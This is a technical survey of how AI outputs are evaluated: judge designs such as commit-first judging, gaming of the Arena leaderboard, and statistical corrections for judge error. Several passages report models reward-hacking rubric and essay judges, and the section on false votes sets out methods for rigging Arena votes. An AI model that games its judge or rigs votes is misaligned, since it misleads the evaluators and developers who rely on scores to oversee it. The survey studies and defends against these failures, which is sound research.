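The judges above could all read a candidate answer before deciding whether it was right. *Commit-first judging* makes the judge write down its own answer before it uses the candidate, then accepts the candidate only if the two match. Zhou tested this with Qwen3-4B on 128 questions. The judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, even though the candidate was in its prompt throughout.

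Telling the judge to solve the problem itself, and to reject the candidate answer if unsure, worked far less well, and the judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Reading the candidate answer first can influence the judge's own calculation, even when it is told to recompute.

Zheng and colleagues had run into the same problem in 2023. When they told GPT-4 to solve each maths question before grading, it often repeated the mistakes in the answers it was shown. GPT-4 had itself generated the reference solution that reduced its failures to 3 in 20, in a separate step beforehand. This was a forerunner of commit-first judging, though GPT-4 still gave the final verdict itself.

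If the judge works independently, its false-positive rate has a ceiling. It can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake, so

F ≤ 1 − s,

where s is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the candidate got wrong. Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of the problems, so F should be at most 7%. A rate of 71.9% shows that the recomputing judge wasn't independent of what it read.

Zhou attributes the whole difference to independence, but commit-first judging also replaces a general score with a strict matching rule and may allow more computation. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the model that solved the problems without seeing the candidate answer could write 2,048 and had its reasoning mode on. A fairer test would give both the same token limit and reasoning setting.

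Having the judge solve the problem without seeing the candidate answer also worked as a training reward. Over three runs with Qwen3-4B, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy at maths stayed about the same.

Commit-first judging needs a judge that can do the task. On the LiveCodeBench programs, it reduced the gap after best-of-16 selection from 38 points to 23 when Qwen3-8B was the judge. With Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had also found in *No Free Labels* (2025) that judges struggle on questions they can't answer themselves. In their tests, a weak judge with good human-written references agreed with people more often than a stronger judge with model-written ones.

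The answer that candidates are meant to match must also stay fixed. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Its accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right, and its accuracy on held-out tests collapsed.

### What evaluation frameworks use by default

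Developers often start from the judge prompts that come with an evaluation framework. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) examined 27 default configurations from eight frameworks, including DeepEval, LangChain and MLflow. Three were for subjective tasks, and none of the other 24 used commit-first judging.

Nine of the 24 default prompts had the judge work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view, the method that failed in Zhou's test. All nine contained text from one earlier prompt, which Gozel traced through a copied typo. Another 13 gave the judge a reference answer. Having the judge commit to its own answer first matters less there, although judges given a correct answer have still accepted content-free responses. The survey covers only defaults, which developers may change. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators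 and so has an interest in finding faults, but anyone can check the prompts.

### Two programming tasks

Gozel then tested one of these defaults, DeepEval's G-Eval, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for 12 rounds, and the best two in each round served as starting points for the next. Half of a program's score came from unit tests and half from the judge. Held-out tests checked whether each program was correct. Gozel counted a program as misjudged if it scored at least 0.8 but failed any held-out test.

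One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The default judge misjudged 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in the other. The typical faulty program also merged intervals with a gap between them, turning (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). The judge identified the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and gave the program full marks for it. None of the visible tests exposed the fault.

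This is weaker evidence about optimisation than it first appears. So few programs were judged correctly in either run that the fault must have been common from the beginning, and the gap between score and correctness opened in the first round. Selection may only have preserved a mistake that Sonnet 5 was already making and Opus 4.8 shared. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller judge, misjudged only 4 of 96 programs.

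With commit-first judging, Opus 4.8 solved the task once before any scoring began, and the evaluator compared each program with that solution. The number of misjudged programs fell to zero in both runs. On a second task, parsing written durations, the number rose from 37 and 41 under the default to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution wrongly accepted malformed input. In one run, the programs ended with the same held-out score as that solution, 0.667, while the evaluator gave them 0.99. Under the default judge, despite its errors, the programs were fully correct by the last round in both runs.

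Gozel recommends first checking whether the judge can solve the task, which costs a few pence. In three attempts at each task, Opus 4.8 solved the interval task once and never solved the duration task. Gozel concludes that this check predicts where commit-first judging is safe. But a judge that solves a task one time in three is unreliable for grading, and commit-first judging may have worked on the interval task partly because Opus 4.8 happened to commit to a correct solution. Asking the judge for several solutions and comparing them would be safer than relying on one.

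The experiment covers four small tasks. Sonnet 5 wrote correct programs from the start on two of them, and the main comparisons were run twice on the other two, where something went wrong. Gozel's rule for admitting tasks, set before the runs, would have excluded all four, mostly because they had too few held-out tests. This evidence is enough to show that commit-first judging can backfire, but not how often it does.

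### Essays and other open-ended answers

Neither Zhou nor Gozel covers tasks such as essays, where the judge has no single answer to commit to. A judge could write its own essay first, but a good essay needn't resemble it. Kumar and colleagues found that a correct reference summary made a judge worse at checking other summaries, which suggests that writing an essay first would do harm. Zhou proposes having the judge commit to a rubric instead, but hasn't tested this.

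Optimising against a judge can go wrong on such tasks. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds, using scores and comments from another copy of GPT-3.5. The judge's scores rose well above those of human raters, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4. With GPT-3.5, it was no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts, so part of the problem was that they had been seeing the same ones.

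A model can also learn to exploit a judge's biases without being told what they are. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a secret bonus to a rubric judge's score for one feature at a time, such as self-praise or certain words. They trained Qwen3-4B against this judge in eight set-ups, and in six the model learned to exploit the bonus. It generally did so sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. After training with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

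A stronger training judge reduces reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions and had three frontier models check the training judge's verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Across all the runs, a third of the mistakes came from criteria with two requirements, where the training judge gave credit for meeting only one.

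Even accurate marking didn't ensure better answers. With the stronger training judge, frontier models preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric and the original model's when they didn't. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, and training made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. Only model judges compared these answers, so no human judgments confirm that they got worse.

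## Choosing and tuning models for public voting leaderboards

A developer can raise its model's rank even when people, rather than a model, judge the outputs. It can test many versions of the model and publish only the one that scores best, or train on the leaderboard's own prompts and votes. False votes can also raise a model's rank. Most of the evidence comes from Arena, where users vote without knowing which models they are comparing.

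### Luck and real appeal

Suppose a developer submits K equally good versions of a model. Each rating contains a random error, because only a limited number of people vote on each version. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the highest rating is too high by an average of

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] · σ,

where each Z is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first factor is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 equally good versions should therefore score about 20 points too high. A model has an error of about that size after 1,200 votes against equally strong opponents, and four times as many votes would halve it.

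*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses real Arena votes to estimate how many points a model gains when the best of 27 versions is chosen. The gain was 45 points with a median of 163 votes per model. With 3,464 votes, the median for a newly listed model, the projected gain was 10 points, which is still worth a few places near the top. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's first-ranked model won 58% of comparisons with the 20th, which corresponds to a lead of 56 points, or about three points per place.

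Fresh votes reduce or remove this kind of gain, because being lucky in the first batch doesn't make a version more likely to be lucky in the next. If the leaderboard keeps the old votes and adds an equal number of new ones, a 20-point error shrinks to about 10. If it discards the old votes, the expected error is zero.

Versions usually also differ in how much voters actually like them. If their true ratings also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-scoring version of 27 will score about 28 points above the average version. Half of that lead is luck and will disappear with new votes. The other 14 points will remain because Arena's voters prefer that version, though whether it is a better model depends on why they prefer it.

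### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised its second place on Arena. But the model on Arena was an experimental version that Meta hadn't released, which its announcement described as "optimized for conversationality". With style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, the experimental version came fifth.

The operators of Arena, then called LMArena, responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this model for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, promised to update their policies and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked about 32nd.

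The difference is too large to be luck. Voters preferred the experimental version, and new votes would probably have shown the same preference, but its rating was little help in judging the model people could download. Style control lowered the experimental version by only three places, so length and formatting probably explain just part of its advantage.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

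Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. It analysed 2 million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they say Cohere's experience there prompted the study.

The study identified private tests by collecting comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asking the unnamed models who had made them. By this count, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google had ten. Models sometimes misidentify their maker, so these numbers are approximate. The study didn't have the private versions' final scores, so it can't show how much Meta gained by choosing among them.

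The researchers therefore submitted models of their own. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it probably includes some real difference in appeal to voters.

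Their simulation of larger tests is less useful. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another reports about 50 points from 20. Neither figure measures luck alone, because the simulated versions also differed in true strength.

Singh and colleagues also criticised how Arena retires models. Arena had listed 47 models as retired, but they found 205 that it had almost stopped showing to users. Retirement can distort a ranking when users' questions change, because a retired model keeps its old results but gets no votes on the new kinds of question. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the others.

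### Training on Arena's prompts and votes

Developers also learn from Arena what its users ask and which answers they like. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9% combined. On some days Arena included a single model from Google or OpenAI in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest rate for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Developers who test private versions on Arena receive additional prompts from those tests.

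These prompts help predict later ones. In January, 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models had received in December 2024 appeared again word for word.

To test the value of this data, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 Arena-Hard questions, which also come from Arena users. The researchers also tested the three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark whose questions don't come from Arena.

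| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The Arena data didn't make the model more knowledgeable. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it can't show whether the model's answers to open-ended questions improved. Prompts from users of another chat service would have been a better test of that.

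Training on what real users ask is also a sensible way to build a chatbot. It becomes gaming when Arena's users and the people the model is meant to serve want different things. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that includes dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of these findings. It objects that Singh and colleagues estimated the gain from private testing using an arbitrary spread of simulated scores. LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. This is close to Messing's projection and far more credible than 100 points. LMArena adds that any larger gain must come from a better model and that helping developers find their best model is good, but this is true only if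 voters' preferences track quality.

LMArena also correctly points out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores don't conflict. But a developer allowed to publish only the higher score still benefits from the difference.

On favouritism, Arena replies that any developer may test as many versions as the platform has room for, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It counts nine unreleased models from Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as from companies such as OpenAI or xAI. It also rejects the charge of an "unstated policy", because its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promises to state explicitly that everyone may test several versions, so the old rules were probably unclear about this.

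The dispute over open models' share of the leaderboard's data is mostly about what counts as open. LMArena objects to a figure of 8.8% and gives 40.9% instead. The lower figure leaves out models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose training data and code are not. Singh and colleagues report another 29.7% for those, for a total of nearly 39%. LMArena says the number of comparisons is unequal because it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

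Finally, LMArena objects that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of questions graded by a model, so the training experiment doesn't show that Arena data would double a model's success with human voters. The objection is fair because the researchers never submitted the three trained models to Arena.

### The current rules

Arena has since changed its rules several times, most recently in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, but it has fully adopted only one of the paper's five recommendations.

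| Recommendation | Current rule | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score and allow no withdrawals | Developers get the results of unreleased models privately and may withdraw those models | No |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Several versions allowed, "subject to our system's constraints" | No |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Retirement can depend on availability, newer versions, price and rating | No |
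| Choose the pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances of selection, with adjustments | Partly |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list | Yes |

The rule for pairing models has at least become more even. The policy that LMArena (2025) published that May gave the ten highest-rated models three times the normal weight when selecting pairs.

Arena has also acted on lucky scores. Under its May 2025 policy, it marked a score as provisional only if more than ten models had been in private testing at once, and removed the mark after 2,000 fresh votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a broader "preliminary" label replaced that mark in September 2025. The label now applies to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, until "enough" fresh votes arrive. The policy doesn't define "enough" or state whether the old votes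 still count towards the rating afterwards.

Another rule addresses the problem in the Maverick case. Arena can list a model's score up to two weeks before general release if the developer confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The written confirmation is required only for early listings, and all other models must be publicly available before they appear on the leaderboard.

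Publishing every score wouldn't completely remove the advantage of submitting several versions. Hays and colleagues show that even identical copies with public results give a developer extra chances at a high rank, because the developer benefits from whichever copy ranks highest. They propose that each developer rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict that order, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores.

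Suppose Cohere had ranked its two identical copies in advance. If the first-ranked copy had scored 1069 and the second 1052, both scores would stand, but if the scores were reversed, both copies would get 1052. Cohere's best score would always be that of its first-ranked copy, so submitting a second wouldn't give it another chance at a higher score. Arena's current rules don't include this method.

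### False votes

To cheat by voting, an attacker first has to work out which model wrote an answer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that this is easy when the attacker chooses the prompt. They collected answers to the same prompts from 22 models and trained simple classifiers on the words. With the best prompts, the classifiers were more than 95% accurate at telling whether a chosen model had written an answer. The team included several of Arena's developers.

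Huang and colleagues then simulated an attack using 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted only when the classifier detected the target model.

| Move in the simulated ranking | False votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more prompts than votes because the target model rarely appears. The researchers did not attack the real site, and Arena's operators said at the time that they knew of no attempts to do so.

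Without defences, the attack would cost about $440, mostly for training the classifiers. If Arena ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new prompt and classifier each time, at about $2.20 each. Moving from second to first would then cost roughly $99,000. Ignoring repeated prompts wouldn't stop a model's own developer, who can recognise its answers from server logs or a hidden watermark.

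Logins, limits on each account and tests that separate people from bots also make manipulation harder. A statistical check for unusual voting caught a simulated attacker who voted at random whenever the target model was absent, but missed one who followed the public ranking instead. Publishing slightly altered ratings would expose that attacker too, but would make the leaderboard less accurate.

By May 2025, Arena had bot protection, a daily limit on votes from each IP address and a filter for very common prompts. In September it began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. It hasn't published how many false votes these measures stop.

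*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) points out that an attacker can also raise a model's rank by voting in comparisons that don't include it, for instance by lowering a rival's rating. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested this on about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 false votes moved some models up as many as 20 places. A rise of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000.

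They also found two methods that need no false votes. In the first, the attacker votes honestly but asks only the kinds of question the target model answers well. Adding comparisons in Hungarian moved Reka Core from 33rd to 18th place. Filters for dishonest voters wouldn't catch this because no single vote looks wrong, but giving each group of prompts equal weight might.

The second method is to enter extra copies of another model. If the target beats some weak model more often than its rivals do, each extra copy gives the target another set of easy wins. Ten copies raised models by up to 15 places. Giving more weight to wins by strong models cut that maximum to eight places, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81 places.

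All of these results come from old data, and the main results on false votes assume that the attacker can identify the models. The number of false votes needed also grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes on the leaderboard. Arena's main text leaderboard has over 5 million votes, so an attack that took 2,000 votes in this test might take about 100,000 there. Huang and colleagues' figures are much lower even though they used a larger set of votes, probably because their attacker aimed every vote at one model, often one with relatively few votes. Newly released models and Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for coding and search, are therefore the easiest targets.

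### Arena's customers

Arena began as a university project but now earns money from the companies it ranks. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that its annualised revenue reached $100 million in June, up from $30 million in December. This revenue comes from selling model developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Customers pay for what they use, so it could fall quickly.

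Some of these companies have also invested in Arena, according to TechCrunch's description of its episode *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*. In it, TechCrunch asks whether money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic creates a conflict of interest. The founders respond by citing "structural neutrality". In CryptoRank's summary, their argument is that Arena takes money from all the major AI companies, so no single one can control it.

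That reasonably answers the worry that Arena might favour one large company over another. It doesn't address an advantage that paying companies might share over developers that pay nothing, which is closer to Singh and colleagues' complaint. Even if Arena never adjusts a rating for a customer, detailed analyses of what its voters like could help paying companies tune their models to those voters. Arena does have a strong reason to stay honest, because its service loses much of its value if people stop trusting the rankings.

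Outsiders could check the rankings more easily if they had all the votes. In May 2025 LMArena promised to publish every vote behind the public leaderboard from that July. Its current policy commits it to publishing only "a fraction of the data" and doesn't mention the paid service.

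## Correcting judge scores and scoring without a gold standard

Style control removes only the effects of features that someone has thought to measure. A more general method does not require knowing why the judge errs. People label a small sample of outputs, the evaluator counts how often the judge gets them wrong, and a formula uses that error rate to correct the judge's total. A second kind of method scores the information an output carries instead of asking the judge whether the output is good.

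### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Solving the pass-rate formula p = a·T + (1 − a)·F for the model's accuracy gives

a = (p − F) / (T − F).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in T and F as well as in p. Without the correction, a judge with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3 overrates every model below 75% accuracy and underrates every model above it.

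They tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes set aside to estimate the judge's error rates. The correction reduced the bias for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

The correction beats averaging the human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time, even with unlimited judge verdicts and a model accuracy of 50%, the most favourable value. None of the seven judges they tried on Arena votes was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. The shortfall may be partly because people often disagree about which answer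 is better. On AlpacaEval, an easier case, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which statisticians introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate T and F. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the labelled outputs and applies the same shift to the rest:

estimate = pass rate on unlabelled outputs + average of (human label − judge verdict) on labelled outputs.

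Suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers, the judge passes 72% and people pass 60%. The judge's pass rate is 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 58%. A refined version, PPI++, also adjusts the judge's weight. If the judge's verdicts predict the human labels poorly, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate becomes the plain average of the labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) works out when, in large samples, methods of this kind are strictly more precise than the error-rate correction.

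The error-rate correction requires T and F to be the same on the labelled and unlabelled outputs, while prediction-powered inference requires the judge's average error to be the same. If 25% of the labelled answers and 50% of the new ones are correct, the judge with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3 passes 45% of the labelled answers, 20 points too many, and 60% of the new ones. Prediction-powered inference then estimates that 60 − 20 = 40% of the new answers are correct, which is too low. The error-rate correction gives the true figure, (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50%. This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for the error-rate correction, the older of the two methods.

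### Limiting how bad the judge can be

With few labels, estimates of T and F can land far from their true values. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate a, T and F together by maximum likelihood, with limits on T and F. Each labelled answer contributes the probability of its label and verdict, such as (1 − a)·F for a wrong answer that the judge accepts. Each unlabelled answer contributes p if the judge accepts it and 1 − p if not. A program finds the values that make all the observations most probable, but it may choose T and F only from ranges that the labelled answers make plausible. (The researchers estimate a failure rate instead of an accuracy, which swaps the labels but leaves the mathematics unchanged.)

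The limits make the estimate less variable but add some bias. On data about toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method had a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than prediction-powered inference and similar methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately lowered the error by up to about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce. Since squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, the largest reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 40% more labels.

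The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same model. The theory also covers only fixed values of T and F, whereas in practice the ranges for T and F come from the same labels that the program then fits. If the fixed values are slightly wrong, adding more data never removes the bias.

### Out-of-date error rates

Training against a judge changes the judge's error rates, so a correction based on old ones can fail badly. In Zhou's self-play experiment, the judge had T = 0.964 and F = 0.651 before training. Afterwards T was 0.965 and F was 0.906. With a true accuracy of 0.20, the new pass rate is

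0.20 × 0.965 + 0.80 × 0.906 = 0.918.

An evaluator who measured the error rates before training would calculate

(0.918 − 0.651) / (0.964 − 0.651) = 0.85.

The model is right 20% of the time, so the corrected figure of 85% is hardly better than the raw 92%. Prediction-powered inference with labels from before training would subtract the old gap of 51 points and give 41%, still about twice the true accuracy. A leaderboard that measured its judge's errors once and reused the result would reward developers for finding wrong answers that the judge accepts.

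The new error rates give the right answer, (0.918 − 0.906)/(0.965 − 0.906) = 0.20. But the denominator is now only 0.059, so the correction multiplies any error in the pass rate by 17. An error of 0.02 moves the corrected accuracy by 0.34. Even if the evaluator knew T and F exactly and judged all 1,319 test questions, the 95% interval would extend about 25 percentage points either side of the corrected accuracy.

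In practice, the evaluator must estimate T and F too. If they are estimated from 250 new human labels, the corrected accuracy would have a standard error of about 32 points, compared with 2.5 points from averaging those labels directly. When a judge accepts right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, the evaluator should ignore the judge.

### Error rates that differ between models

The same failure can occur when nobody has trained against the judge. Labels are expensive, so evaluators are tempted to measure T and F on one model's answers and use them for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B really was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these results:

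| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error-rate correction, shared rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate correction, separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared rates made a wrong result much worse while making it look certain. The judge distinguished right from wrong answers far better for Qwen (T − F = 0.38) than for Gemma (T − F = 0.09). Using separate rates removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the right model first but overstated its lead.

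Fiedler recommends reporting T − F for each model and treating a large difference between models as a warning. However, the shared correction can mislead even when the difference is small. On the maths questions, the two models were almost tied and their difference in T − F was within the margin of error, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

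### How many labels a judge can save

Better statistics can't fully make up for a weak judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the best unbiased method can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference reaches this limit when judge verdicts are plentiful. If the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2. So 1,000 human labels plus any number of verdicts are worth at most 2,000 labels alone.

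For Zhou's judge, the general formula gives a factor of 1.09 before self-play and less than 1.01 afterwards, so self-play training removed nearly all of the little value the judge's verdicts had.

The limit of 2 matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge. It doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when a strong judge grades a weak model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 4. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench with yes-or-no verdicts, the factor stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The proof assumes that evaluators choose the labelled outputs at random and use an unbiased method. Shen and colleagues' method accepts some bias, so the proof doesn't cover it.

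High agreement alone doesn't show that a judge reduces the number of labels needed. If a model is 95% accurate, a judge that marks every answer correct agrees with the truth 95% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong.

A weak judge can reverse a ranking when it uses its own answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Models A and B also get those 80 right, and A gets 10 of the other 20 right while B gets 15. A matches the judge on 90 questions, including 10 where both are wrong, but B matches it on only 85, so B scores lower even though it is more accurate. Gozel found that commit-first judging has the same weakness.

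### Peer prediction

Economists face a similar problem when they pay people for opinions that nobody can check. *Peer prediction*, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's report on the same thing.

One simple version rewards two reviewers for agreeing more often on the same paper than on different papers. Suppose half of all research papers are good, and each reviewer independently recognises a paper's quality 80% of the time. Their verdicts agree 68% of the time on the same paper and 50% of the time on different papers, so the reward is the difference, 18 percentage points. If one reviewer approves everything and the other is honest, both rates are 50% and the reward is zero. If both approve everything, both rates are 100% and the reward is again zero.

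Honesty is therefore a good strategy as long as the other reviewer is honest, but the two could earn more by colluding. If half of all titles have an even number of words and both reviewers approved exactly those papers, they would always agree on the same paper and agree half the time on different ones, for a payment of 50 points. The payment rewards shared information about the paper, even if that information has nothing to do with quality.

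### GEM

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, adapt this idea to written text. They compare a candidate review x of a paper with another person's review y, which needn't be correct or even good. Their score, GEM, estimates how much x helps a language model predict y:

score(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y).

Averaged over many papers, this estimates the *mutual information* between the two sets of reviews, meaning how much knowing one reveals about the other. Before scoring, GPT-4o rewrites both reviews in a standard style so that shared phrasing doesn't count. A variant, GEM-S, also gives the language model the paper's abstract when it calculates both probabilities, so that a review gets no credit for repeating the abstract.

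Xu and colleagues prove that removing information from reviews can raise their average score by at most a small error ε. If model L's reviews could be produced by deleting or scrambling parts of model H's, without looking at the papers again, then H's average score is at least L's minus ε. The proof requires unlimited data and a language model whose probabilities are within ε of the true ones, which they call a strong assumption. It doesn't rank two reviewers who noticed different things, or show that a more informative review is more accurate.

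They then altered human reviews of 300 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR and measured how the scores changed, in standard deviations:

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Replace it with one written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Have GPT-4o rephrase it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
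| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The GPT-4o judge gave higher scores to reviews by a model that had never seen the full paper, whereas GEM and GEM-S gave them lower scores. Neither GEM score rose significantly after rephrasing or padding. The GPT-4o judge was still slightly better on honest text. Its scores for student reviews of project proposals had a correlation of 0.54 with an instructor's grades, compared with 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.43 for GEM.

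These were fixed edits, and nobody searched for the text that GEM would score highest. As with a hidden reference, a system can't run that search without the other review, but it can guess what most reviewers will write. Several large models outscored the average human reviewer on GEM. The researchers suspect this was because the models repeated strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had already stated. When the researchers controlled for those statements, the human reviewers came first. A reviewer who finds a serious flaw that everyone else missed may also get little credit, since the flaw doesn't help predict the other reviews.

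GEM also needs some original human reviews. Xu and colleagues warn that GPT-4o could unfairly get the highest score if it wrote all the comparison reviews.

### Recognising a shared source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask the judge a simpler question. It sees two responses and decides whether they are about the same source, such as the same article. Some pairs really do share a source and others are shuffled. The score is

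share of real pairs that the judge matches − share of shuffled pairs that it wrongly matches.

A judge that matches 85% of the real pairs and 10% of the shuffled ones scores 0.75. This score is a lower bound on *total-variation mutual information*, a measure of how different real pairs are from shuffled ones. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025), which builds on the method, explains that a yes-or-no question is enough because the best possible decision rule for total variation gives only two answers. A perfect judge's score would therefore equal this mutual information.

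This design would give the null model an expected score of zero. A constant response looks the same in real and shuffled pairs, so it affects the judge equally often in both.

Robertson and Koyejo base a more general claim of resistance to gaming on the *data-processing inequality*. This theorem implies that rewriting a response can't add information about a source unless the writer consults the source again, so padding and paraphrase can't increase the true mutual information. But the benchmark measures only what the judge detects, and a rewrite that makes the source easier to recognise can raise that score. The theorem also doesn't ensure that a high-scoring response is accurate, since a summary that reverses every claim in an article is still easy to match with another summary of the article.

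Another drawback of the original method is that the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of models, so doubling the models roughly quadruples the evaluations.

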